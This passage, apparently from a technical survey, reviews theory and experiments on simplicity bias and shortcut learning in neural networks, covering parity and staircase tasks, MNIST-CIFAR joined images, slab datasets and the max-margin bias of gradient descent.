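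The same authors trained networks with 100 hidden units on features from a frozen image network. On a two-class set of photographs, accuracy in the feature-learning regime was 93.1%. When they kept only one direction of each input and took the rest from another photograph, accuracy fell only to 89.9%, but the logits changed by 29%. In the linearised regime, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.1% and the logits changed by 37%. The other directions' share of the output was reduced but not eliminated, a weaker effect than the theorem predicts for a fully converged network.

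### How small units choose a direction

The theorems of Morwani and colleagues require data that a linear function can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, remove this requirement for the early part of training. They consider very small initial weights, cross-entropy and a slightly smoothed ReLU. While the outputs are near zero, all residuals are about 0.5 and the units do not influence one another. Each unit then turns towards directions v in which the function

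G(v) = average of y × ReLU(v · x)

is large, or very negative if the unit's outgoing weight is negative. Units that reach the best directions outgrow the rest by a factor that increases without limit as the initial weights shrink. However many hidden units the network has, only a few directions matter at the end of this stage.

This lets us compare a shortcut with an exclusive-or before the residuals have changed. In the data of LaBonte and Muthukumar, without the noise inputs, G is ρ − 1/2 along the shortcut. The best direction that uses the exclusive-or may include a little of the shortcut, and its G is √(1/8 + (ρ − 3/4)²) for ρ ≥ 3/4. At ρ = 0.95, G is 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.41 for the exclusive-or. At ρ = 0.8, the values are 0.30 and 0.36. The shortcut has the larger G only if ρ exceeds 0.875, so units that start small enough should learn mainly the exclusive-or when ρ is below that.

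With many noise inputs, by contrast, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the network learns the shortcut first for any fixed ρ above 1/2. A randomly initialised unit then has very little weight along the exclusive-or directions, and its weight on the shortcut grows large before it can turn towards them. Whether a linear feature is easier to learn therefore depends on its correlation with the label, the number of irrelevant inputs and the size of the initial weights.

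Tsoy and Konstantinov follow training to the end only for data that cluster around four points in an exclusive-or pattern. By then, every unit that retains a share of the output points in one of four directions. The proof assumes that a four-unit network would converge in the same way, an assumption they support with simulations and partial proofs. These data contain no easier competing feature. The network instead loses the variety of its random initial weights, which might have been useful for another task.

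They looked for such a loss in an 18-layer image network trained on MNIST digits joined to CIFAR photographs. At various stages of training, they fitted a new classifier to the last layer, using images in which the digit no longer matched the photograph. With a light penalty on the classifier's weights, its accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. Information about the photograph could still be decoded, but its signal had become much weaker relative to the digit's.

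### Stopping with errors left over

A network can also permanently neglect part of its training signal while the loss is still well above zero. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies squared-error regression where the targets are a linear function of the d-dimensional inputs plus random noise. A wide enough network could fit every target exactly, but with small initial weights and at least about d³ log d examples, it converges to a nearly linear function made of two effective ReLU units, each the least-squares fit to half of the data.

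Almost every example still has an error at this solution. Learning stops because each unit responds to all the examples in its half, and their errors cancel in the gradient. Gradient starvation would instead require the errors themselves to become small. The proof also depends on restrictive assumptions about the data, including a gap around the plane where the linear function is zero.

Boursier and Flammarion present this result as a benefit, because the network ignores label noise and so predicts better on new data. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs. It shows that having enough hidden units does not guarantee that training will use them, but it does not show that a network would ignore a genuine nonlinear feature.

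### A core feature that stays where it started

In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove a result that mainly concerns the order in which features are learned, although it looks like strong suppression. Each input consists of patches, of which one contains a core feature of strength β_c, another contains a shortcut of strength β_s, and the rest contain noise. The convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch and cubes each filter's response instead of using ReLU. Both features are linear, and they differ only in strength and reliability.

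Because of the cube, a filter's response u to a feature grows in proportion to u² rather than u:

u′ = A u²

For the core feature, A is at most about β_c³. For the shortcut, it is at least about β_s³(2ρ − 1), since the examples on which the shortcut fails subtract from it. The responses grow slowly for a long time and then explosively, so a modest difference in A produces a very large gap between them. Suppose both responses start equal, ρ is close to 1 and the core feature is half as strong as the shortcut. When the shortcut's response begins to grow explosively, the core feature's has grown by only 14%.

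At that point, the theorem gives a worst-group accuracy of zero, with the core feature still near its initial value. The network learns the shortcut first whenever β_c³ < β_s³(2ρ − 1). It learns the core feature first if that feature is stronger than the shortcut, even when the groups are unbalanced.

However, the growth equation for the core feature does not contain the shortcut. During the period the theorem covers, the core feature would have grown about as slowly without the shortcut, just as weak modes do in deep linear networks. Starvation could begin afterwards, once the shortcut has lowered the loss, but Deng and colleagues do not analyse that stage.

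| Analysis | Main assumptions | What it proves about the neglected feature | Does the easy feature cause the neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Hinge loss, first layer only, a few large-batch steps | Slab has a negligible share | Suggested by the gradient formula, not proved |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Logistic loss, fresh data, minority share below 1/log d | Exclusive-or is delayed, with minority accuracy near zero | Yes, with an approximate benchmark |
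| Morwani and colleagues, feature-learning regime | Cross-entropy, infinite width, γ ≥ 1, convergence | Nonlinear features are absent | Yes |
| Morwani and colleagues, linearised regime | One slab dataset, infinite width, γ ≥ 7 | Slabs never change a prediction | Not tested |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Cross-entropy, tiny initial weights, four clusters, assumed convergence of a four-unit network | Other directions lose their share | No competing feature |
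| Boursier and Flammarion | Squared error, tiny initial weights, about d³ log d examples | Network never fits the label noise | No competing feature |
| Deng and colleagues | Logistic loss, cubic units, stronger shortcut | Core feature is late | No, up to the time covered |

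## Parity functions with an easier shortcut: how much the harder feature is slowed

In the theorems on two-layer networks, the easy feature is linear and the hard one is not. Qiu and colleagues made both features nonlinear and gave each a degree, so they could raise the shortcut's difficulty step by step toward the core feature's. They also derived an estimate of how much a shortcut, once learned, slows the learning of the core feature.

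### Parities and staircases

Each input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1. A parity function of degree k multiplies k of the bits together. For the four bits (+1, −1, −1, +1), the parity is +1, and flipping any single bit changes it to −1. Someone who knows only three of the four bits can therefore do no better than guess the parity. Apart from its sign, the exclusive-or is the parity of degree 2.

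A staircase function of degree 4 adds up four parities, each with one more bit than the last:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

For the same four bits, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. Qiu and colleagues use only the sign of the sum and count zero as positive, so the function's value is +1. Flipping x₁ reverses the sign of every term and changes the value to −1, but flipping x₄ leaves it at +1. The first bit alone predicts the value on 11 of the 16 possible inputs.

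A network can therefore learn a staircase one bit at a time, with each term building on the one before. *The staircase property* (2021) proves that networks with a particular sparse design learn such functions in polynomial time. A parity has no such intermediate steps. Leap complexity, a measure reviewed in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), is the number of new bits that a network must combine at once. It is 1 for a staircase of any degree and k for a parity of degree k.

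Qiu and colleagues label each input with the value of a core function of some of its bits. A shortcut function, usually of lower degree, uses other bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. With probability ρ, they draw an input at random from those on which the two functions agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. In the parity data, the core bits on their own are uniformly random whatever the value of ρ. A change in how fast the network learns the core feature must therefore come from the shortcut.

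### Why the lower degree comes first

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explained how gradient descent finds the relevant bits of a single parity. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights all start at +1, the unit is on (its output is nonzero) when most of the bits are +1. The gradient on weight i averages y × xᵢ over the inputs for which the unit is on. If the label y is a parity of degree k that includes xᵢ, multiplying by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves the product of the other k − 1. The gradient on that weight is therefore proportional to the correlation between this product and a majority vote of all n bits.

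For k = 2, the product is a single bit, and every bit slightly affects the vote. A product of three bits is much less correlated with the vote, and a product of nine is almost uncorrelated with it. In general, the push shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2). If the shortcut is imperfect, the push is also multiplied by 2ρ − 1. The following table applies the exact formula to inputs of 21 bits and a core parity of degree 10.

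| Degree of the shortcut | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's push at ρ = 0.9, as a multiple of the core's | 480 | 25 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| ρ at which the two pushes are equal | 0.501 | 0.516 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

(Each feature also pushes the weights on bits outside it, which the table leaves out.)

With random starting signs, the pushes on a parity's bits help a unit only if they fit together. In Barak and colleagues' construction, a random unit has suitable signs for a given parity with probability 2^(−k). Among 100 units, about six would suit a shortcut of degree 4, but each unit has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of suiting a core feature of degree 10. Networks of this width learned the degree-10 parity anyway, so the condition used in the proof is not necessary in practice.

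Qiu and colleagues use these pushes to prove that a network can learn the shortcut parity first. However, their proof is for a modified training method, which takes one large gradient step on the hidden layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the outgoing weights.

A network can also be making progress on a core parity while its accuracy on that parity stays flat. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits often grew steadily while accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run and then rose abruptly.

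### The slowdown factor

Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature has to grow on what remains of the residuals. To calculate how much remains, Qiu and colleagues split the logit into two parts:

logit = h₁ + h₂

The part h₁ depends only on the shortcut bits. The analysis assumes that h₁ has already reached the best logit for a classifier that sees only those bits, which is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) in the direction the shortcut indicates. The part h₂ comes from the rest of the network and is still close to zero.

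With 1,000 examples at ρ = 0.9, the shortcut is right on 900, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of them. Each of these residuals is 0.1, so they add up to 90. On the 100 exceptions, each residual is 0.9, which also adds up to 90. The total is 180, whereas without a shortcut every residual would start at 0.5 and the total would be 500.

Because the two groups now carry equal weight in the gradient, the shortcut no longer has any correlation with the label in the data as h₂ receives it. The gradient on the core weights points in the same direction as it would without a shortcut, but it is only 180/500 = 0.36 times as large. For other values of ρ, the average residual is 2ρ(1 − ρ) instead of 0.5, so the gradient shrinks by the factor

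4ρ(1 − ρ)

| ρ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core gradient relative to no shortcut | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |

An imperfect shortcut therefore delays learning of the core feature but doesn't remove its training signal. When the shortcut is perfect (ρ = 1), the signal approaches zero during training but never reaches it, because the best shortcut logit is infinite.

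The shortcut's degree matters even though it does not appear in the factor. The network learns a simpler shortcut sooner, so the core feature's gradient is reduced for more of training. If the network took as long to learn the shortcut as the core feature, the reduction would come too late to have much effect.

The estimate depends on the split, which may not hold in a real run. The core weights may already have grown by the time the shortcut reaches its best logit, and some units may respond to both features. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training leads to the assumed state, and they leave an analysis of the whole run to future work. LaBonte and Muthukumar later analyzed the whole run for an exclusive-or with a linear shortcut, but only for exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

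### How long the networks took

In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units, using cross-entropy loss and a fresh sample of 10,000 examples in each epoch. They measured speed by the number of epochs needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95.

Every shortcut slowed learning of the core feature, even when the shortcut was nearly as complex, and shortcuts of lower degree slowed it more. The number of epochs needed to learn the core feature changed little as ρ rose to about 0.8, then climbed steeply. At ρ = 0.9, the network still learned the core feature eventually, as the formula predicts for any imperfect shortcut.

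Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the apparent threshold in ρ. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only if ρ is high enough. According to the formula for these gradients, this could explain the threshold for a shortcut of degree 8 and a core feature of degree 10, whose initial gradients are equal at ρ = 0.77. It can't explain a threshold of 0.8 for a shortcut of degree 4, which already has the larger initial gradient at ρ = 0.52.

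Their other suggestion, that a strong correlation makes the core feature harder to learn once the network has learned the shortcut, fits better. If learning time is inversely proportional to the core gradient, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes learning take about 1.6 times as long, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the time by a further 16. This smooth increase is easy to mistake for a threshold. The calculation gives only a rough estimate of the epoch counts, because the factor applies only after the network has learned the shortcut and before the core feature itself begins to lower the loss.

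With limited data, a network can fail to learn the core feature well, rather than just learning it late. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 20,000 examples with parity features, many runs settled at a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. The slowdown formula does not cover this case because it assumes that exceptions keep producing large residuals, whereas a network that sees the same exceptions repeatedly can memorise them. The finding that networks eventually learn the core feature is therefore specific to training on unlimited fresh data.

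### Separate units and a lasting shortcut

Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights of individual hidden units, using a shortcut parity of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and ρ = 0.9. Some units developed large weights on the shortcut bits early and kept them. The units that later learned the core feature had not gone through this early rise. Units in a four-layer network trained on staircases split similarly, and core units in one layer drew mainly on core units in the layer below.

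Their explanation is an extreme case of the effect found in the slab and exclusive-or data, where a large weight on the easy feature determines which examples a unit responds to. If the shortcut bits alone decide whether a unit is on, its gradient on every core bit averages to zero, and it can't learn the core feature. In a small network, shortcut units might leave no room in the hidden layer for the core feature, which would suppress it through a mechanism other than gradient starvation.

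The split may be partly due to the data, in which the two features use separate bits. In real data, features often share parts of the input. For instance, in sentence pairs where negation words are the shortcut, removing a negation also changes the meaning the network is supposed to judge.

Evidence of a similar split in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network trained on Waterbirds to predict either the bird or the background. The bird refit gave significant weight to 135 units and the background refit to 72, with six in both. But the last layer of this type of network has 2,048 units, so two random selections of those sizes would share about five. The CelebA counts are also close to chance, with 12 shared units where about ten would be expected. The two features use mostly different units, but the small overlap does not show that training keeps them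 apart.

In the parity experiments with high ρ, the shortcut remained decodable and its units kept large weights long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. When ρ was about 0.6, the shortcut faded.

Cross-entropy helps to explain why the shortcut persists. Suppose the core part of the network contributes a logit of size c in the right direction on every example, and the shortcut part contributes b in the direction the shortcut indicates. The loss is then

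ρ log(1 + e^(−c−b)) + (1 − ρ) log(1 + e^(−c+b))

Qiu and colleagues minimise this over b for different values of c. Solving it for ρ = 0.9 gives:

| Core logit c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shortcut logit b | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Core gradient relative to no shortcut | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The slowdown eases as the network becomes more confident in the core feature, but it does not go away. For large c, Qiu and colleagues' loss is approximately e^(−c)[ρe^(−b) + (1 − ρ)e^b], which is smallest when the shortcut logit b is ½ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or 1.10 for ρ = 0.9. The shortcut therefore keeps at least half of its original logit however confident the network becomes. Qiu and colleagues write that the best shortcut logit tends to zero as c grows without limit, so the case for persistence is stronger than they claim.

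Although the shortcut features persist in the hidden layer, refitting the last layer can change how much the network relies on them. After training on the parity data, the last-layer weights of the core units were on average 1.6 times as large as those of the shortcut units. Refitting the last layer on data with ρ = 0.5 raised the ratio to 57. The network had therefore learned the core feature well enough to classify with it, and much of the shortcut's remaining influence came from the last layer.

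The balance between the features also depends on the step size and the optimiser. The default step size in the Boolean experiments was only 0.0001. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on parity data with 10% exceptions and found that larger steps led to greater reliance on the core feature. They connect this with exceptions that the network misclassifies with high confidence, which have residuals close to 1, so their gradients strongly oppose the shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows the optimiser's effect for Adam on similar Boolean data.

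### Staircases: both features at once

When Qiu and colleagues replaced the parities with staircases, the network no longer learned the shortcut first and the core feature later. With a shortcut of degree 7, a core feature of degree 14 and ρ = 0.9, it learned both functions at the same time, working up from the short terms of each to the long ones.

This is unsurprising given the correlations at the start of training. The first bit of the shortcut staircase has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, and the first bit of the core staircase has a correlation of 0.21, so the core feature's first step is almost as easy to find even though the feature has twice the degree. For parities of degree 4 and 10, by contrast, the shortcut's push is 25 times the core feature's. Simpler staircase shortcuts still slowed the core feature, so the network can suppress a feature it has already begun to learn.

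This matters for methods that try to find the minority group without group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, stops a first network early, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority, and gives them more weight when training a second network. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) instead clusters the examples early in training. Both methods need a point when the network follows the shortcut and has learned little of the core feature, so its errors are the exceptions to the shortcut.

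With staircase functions, there may be no point in training when the network's errors reliably show which group an example belongs to. A network that has learned a few terms of each function still misclassifies many majority examples, because those terms do not determine every label. It also classifies some minority examples correctly, because it has learned part of the core feature.

Qiu and colleagues compared the minority examples inferred by the methods with the true ones at every epoch. Their score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. The methods did well on parity data, but on a harder staircase task (degrees 10 and 14, ρ = 0.9, 60,000 training examples), the best score stayed below 0.5.

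Training a second network on the inferred groups then lowered the core correlation. On the harder staircase task, ordinary training reached a core correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.76 when the shortcut carried no information. Four methods that infer the minority from an early network reached between −0.31 and 0.28. Even the best of these is only slightly above the score of about 0.21 that a network would get by always answering +1, because ties count as +1. The methods also lowered the core correlation on a set of images that paired cats or dogs with trucks or cars, where the shortcut was harder than in the usual benchmarks. Success on benchmarks with a very simple shortcut therefore does not establish that networks generally learn shortcuts before core features.

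## MNIST digits joined to CIFAR photographs: datasets built to test suppression

Parity functions give exact control over a feature's difficulty but look very unlike photographs. To study suppression in images, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class has a zero above an automobile, and every image in the other has a one above a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digit is much easier to learn. A linear classifier can separate zeros from ones, while the image network GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

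The same paper includes synthetic datasets, usually with 50 coordinates, in which the difficulty of each feature is known. On a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1. On a 5-slab or 7-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to separate the classes perfectly. A linear coordinate needs one piece, a 5-slab coordinate needs four, and a 7-slab coordinate needs six. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no single input number carries a feature.

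### Reading the shuffled scores

Shah and colleagues test which half of the image a network uses by shuffling one half at a time among the test images. If a network uses only the digit, shuffling the photographs leaves its accuracy at 100%, while shuffling the digits lowers it to 50%, because about half of the images receive a digit from the wrong class.

Accuracy can miss it when a network uses the photograph only slightly, so the paper also reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC), which measures how well the logits rank the two classes. The AUC is 1 if every logit in one class exceeds every logit in the other, and about 0.5 if the order is random. If the digit moves every logit up or down by 5 and the photograph moves it by 1, shuffling the digits lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves an AUC of about 0.8, because the photograph still affects the order of the logits.

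| Data | Easiest feature | AUC with the easiest feature shuffled | AUC with the other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate, the rest 5-slabs | Linear coordinate | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab coordinate, the rest 7-slabs | 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | Digit | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The last row covers four image networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2), each trained on three different choices of digits and photographs. With an AUC of 0.54, the photograph could still have a faint influence, but shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits almost unchanged. The second row shows that the easy feature does not have to be linear.

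These results show suppression because the networks could learn the neglected slabs when the linear coordinate was removed, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples. Adding more slabs did not prevent suppression. A network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one linear coordinate even when the data contained 249 equally predictive slab coordinates.

The result on the slab data also held when Shah and colleagues changed the optimiser, activation function, dropout or scale of the initial weights. But they stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. The average residual was then at most 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value, so the result could reflect either a long delay in learning the harder features or permanent neglect of them.

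*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) helps test whether networks favour the top half of the image because it is easier or for another reason, such as its position. It varied the difficulty of the top half while keeping the same core feature in the bottom half, then replaced the top half with black after training. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the top half had been the harder feature, and in most cases fell to about 50% when it had been the easier one. Black is an imperfect substitute for a missing digit because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, an empty image resembles a one more than a zero. Even so, the reversal fits an explanation based on ease rather than position.

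### An easy feature that is less accurate

In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative on 10% of the examples by placing it at random between −0.1 and 0.1. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can reach 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 seven-slab coordinates predicts the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks and chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when they shuffled the linear coordinate.

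Gradient starvation does not fully explain this case. A network that uses only the linear coordinate can at best assign each ambiguous example a probability of 0.5, which leaves a residual of 0.5 on a tenth of the data. A tenth of the original training signal therefore remains, all of it from examples that the slabs could classify.

The networks mostly memorised those examples instead. Their training accuracy rose to between 98.4% and 99.9% without any matching gain on new data. Stronger weight decay prevented this, but training and test accuracy both stayed at 95%, even after ten million updates. Memorisation was therefore not the only obstacle, although strong weight decay may itself make the slabs harder to learn.

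Averaging several networks did not help either. In a version where half of the examples were ambiguous, single networks and ensembles of up to ten all reached about 75% accuracy. The networks all relied on the same linear coordinate, so they made the same mistakes.

### Digits that leave something to learn

With joined images, a few examples in which the digit disagreed with the label made a much larger difference. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on data in which the digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the images. At 99% and 95%, the networks learned the photograph well enough that a new linear classifier fitted to their last convolutional layer classified it almost as accurately as a network trained without digits.

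This contrasts sharply with the slab result, where networks did not learn the slabs even though doing so would have helped on 10% of the examples. The harder feature may explain part of the difference. A network receives almost no gradient for a slab at first, whereas photographs of cars and trucks probably also differ in simpler ways, such as typical colours and outlines, which a network can learn gradually. The exceptions also differ, since a misleading digit produces a confident error and a residual near 1, while an ambiguous linear coordinate produces a residual of only about 0.5. Whatever the reason, results from perfectly redundant images do not carry over even to data with 1% exceptions.

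Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, kept each class paired with a single digit but made the digit insufficient to identify the class. Of the four classes, automobiles and cats always appear with a one, while trucks and dogs always appear with another digit. The network therefore needs the photograph to tell an automobile from a cat, but the digit is enough to tell an automobile from a truck.

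On test images with every combination of digit and photograph, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. Yet it labelled 99% of the dogs that appeared with a one as cats, and its accuracy over the four classes was only 49.2%. It had learned to use the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit did not indicate, but it made almost no use of the photograph for the distinction that the digit supplied.

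The residual argument predicts this split. Once the network can read the digit, it still has two equally likely classes to choose from, so the gradient for telling vehicles from animals remains large. No comparable gradient remains for telling automobiles from trucks. However, the two distinctions also differ in difficulty, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of the digit. It does show that these networks can use the photograph when a digit is present.

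### What the hidden layers retain

Shuffling cannot show what the hidden layers represent, so Du refitted the last layer on images in which digits and photographs varied independently. Four-class accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Among images that the refitted network placed in the right category, vehicle or animal, it predicted the right class about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained without digits and 50% for guessing. By this measure, the last hidden layer kept about half of the information that had been missing from the output.

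Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, probed a ResNet-50 layer by layer as it trained on the two-class images. They could partly decode the photograph from earlier layers, but less well from later ones. Training may have contributed little to the decoding from earlier layers, since untrained layers also carry some visual information.

They then tried to remove the easy feature during training. They trained a small auxiliary network to predict the label from an intermediate layer, then trained the layers beneath it until the auxiliary network could no longer do so. The photograph became easier to decode from later layers. With settings chosen to favour the photograph, accuracy on images with shuffled digits rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, while accuracy with shuffled photographs fell from 100% to 48.9%. The network no longer relied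 on the digit, but its accuracy on the photograph was still far below the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached without digits. Removing the easy feature worked much better on coloured digits, where the harder feature was the digit's shape. Accuracy with shuffled colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

A network can also retain the information needed to compute a feature without representing the feature itself. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary strings, a probe could recover a single input bit from the last hidden layer about 80% of the time, even when that bit belonged to a feature unrelated to the label. The exclusive-or of the bits was much harder to recover unless the network was using it. Similarly, a probe that finds traces of a photograph may be detecting simple visual properties that a classifier could still combine to tell cars from trucks.

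### Blocking the directions a network used before

Yunis tested whether a network that ignores the photograph can learn to use it from the same images and labels. He trained a four-layer fully connected network for up to 50 rounds, typically of 2,000 epochs each. After each round, he applied a singular value decomposition to every weight matrix except the last and recorded each matrix's three strongest input directions. He then restarted from new random weights and removed all the directions recorded so far from the weights and from every gradient step.

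To measure how much the network relied on each half of the image, he replaced that half in each test image with one from the opposite class. A network that uses only the replaced half then has an error of 100%, whereas shuffling would give 50%. In the first round, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70% (one figure caption gives 60% and above), and the error from swapping the digits fell below 50%.

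This architecture could therefore learn a signal in the photographs from the original training data, but the course of ordinary training kept the network from using it. The first round also makes short training a less likely explanation, since this network still ignored the photograph after training for far longer than the 500 epochs that Shah and colleagues allowed.

But blocking those directions also made the digits harder to read. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Later rounds used finer and finer curves, and the photograph became important only after the procedure had removed much of the digit's signal. By the fiftieth round, it would have blocked 147 of the 256 directions that feed the second and third layers. The experiment shows that a network starts using the photograph when the digit is no longer easy to read. Gradient starvation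 predicts this, but so do explanations in which the digit determines which hidden units respond.

The Muon optimiser evens out the strengths of the directions in each weight update, which gives weaker directions a larger share, but Yunis found that networks trained with it still ignored the photograph. One possible reason is that the digit and the photograph always occur together, so a single direction in the gradient can contain both, and strengthening it does not favour the photograph. Blocking also failed when Yunis treated the weights as one long vector instead of using the directions within each matrix, probably because a network can satisfy that constraint without changing its features.

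The evidence from the hidden layers is weaker than the evidence from swapping. Yunis fitted a linear probe to the combined middle layers of five networks and recovered the type of vehicle with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from later rounds, the latter with an uncertainty of 3.9 percentage points. The method also did not clearly help larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on part of ImageNet and tested how well a probe could classify CIFAR-100 photographs from their features. Accuracy was 30.4% for groups with blocked directions and 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

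The starting weights can also weaken the preference for an easy feature. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slabs, replaced a slab it did not use with a linear coordinate, and continued training. The network began to use the linear coordinate but still relied partly on the slabs. When they mixed the starting weights with at least an equal share of random ones, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate. Results for networks trained from scratch may therefore overstate suppression in networks that have already learned the harder feature.

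### Features in the same part of the image

Like the parity features, the digit and the photograph occupy separate parts of the input, so a network can discard the photograph by ignoring a fixed region. Suppression does not require separate regions, as the rotated slab data show, and Hermann and Lampinen provide evidence of this from images. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes at a random position and angle, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours.

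When two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to decode from the trained network. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. This order matched how well a probe could decode the properties before training. That suggests a probe of the untrained network can estimate how easy a property is to learn, at least for these images, without counting the pieces of a decision boundary.

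When shape and colour both predicted the label, some layers of AlexNet lost shape information during training. In the controls, where only shape predicted the label, training made shape easier to decode and made properties unrelated to the label harder to decode than in the untrained network. So in the layers that lost shape information when colour was also predictive, shape became less decodable, much as an unrelated property would, even though shape still predicted the label perfectly.

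Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a second property matched one that predicted the label perfectly. As the probability of a match rose from 0.1, which is chance, to 0.8, the second property's decodability hardly changed. It rose slightly above the untrained level only at 0.9. A network that already has a perfect feature thus appears to learn little about another until the two almost always occur together. Even a perfect match did not reliably prevent the weaker feature from being suppressed.

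## A linear classifier that prefers the shortcut to a perfect feature

Classifiers can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is linear and predicts every label. In such cases, neither nonlinearity nor missing information can explain why they neglect the core feature. One explanation is that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the classifier with the largest margin, which may favour the shortcut. This explanation depends on where training ends rather than on which feature the classifier learns first.

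### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose a linear function can separate the two classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on logistic loss, with small enough steps, then produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a logit margin of at least 1. The remainder grows no faster than log log t, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ from any starting weights. An example's distance from the decision boundary is its logit margin divided by the length of w, so the direction of ŵ also keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible.

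This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all margins are large, the examples with the smallest margins supply almost all of the gradient, and the weights become a sum of those examples. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to many losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically falls much more slowly, like 1/log t.

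In the input x = (3y, y), both features predict the label y perfectly, but the first is three times as strong. A margin of at least 1 on every example requires 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (0.3, 0.1). The strong feature then supplies 0.9 of the margin and the weak one 0.1, the same 9 to 1 split as in the deep linear network. The weak feature's contribution keeps growing during training, roughly like 0.1 log t, but its share of the margin does not increase.

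A head start helps the weak feature only temporarily. If the weights start at (0, 2), the weak feature supplies the whole logit at first. Every gradient step points along (3, 1), so the head start stays the same size while the rest of the logit grows. The weak feature's share falls to 28% when the margin reaches 10 and to 19% when the margin reaches 20, which takes about 49 million units of time.

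### Fitting the exceptions with noise

This calculation does not explain why a classifier would use an imperfect shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a core feature equal to the label y and a shortcut equal to +B or −B, whose sign matches y in most examples. If w and v are the weights on the two features, a margin of at least 1 requires w + Bv ≥ 1 on the majority, where the signs match, and w − Bv ≥ 1 on the minority, where they differ. Adding the two conditions gives w ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest norm is w = 1 and v = 0. The largest-margin classifier therefore ignores the shortcut, however large it is and however rarely it fails.

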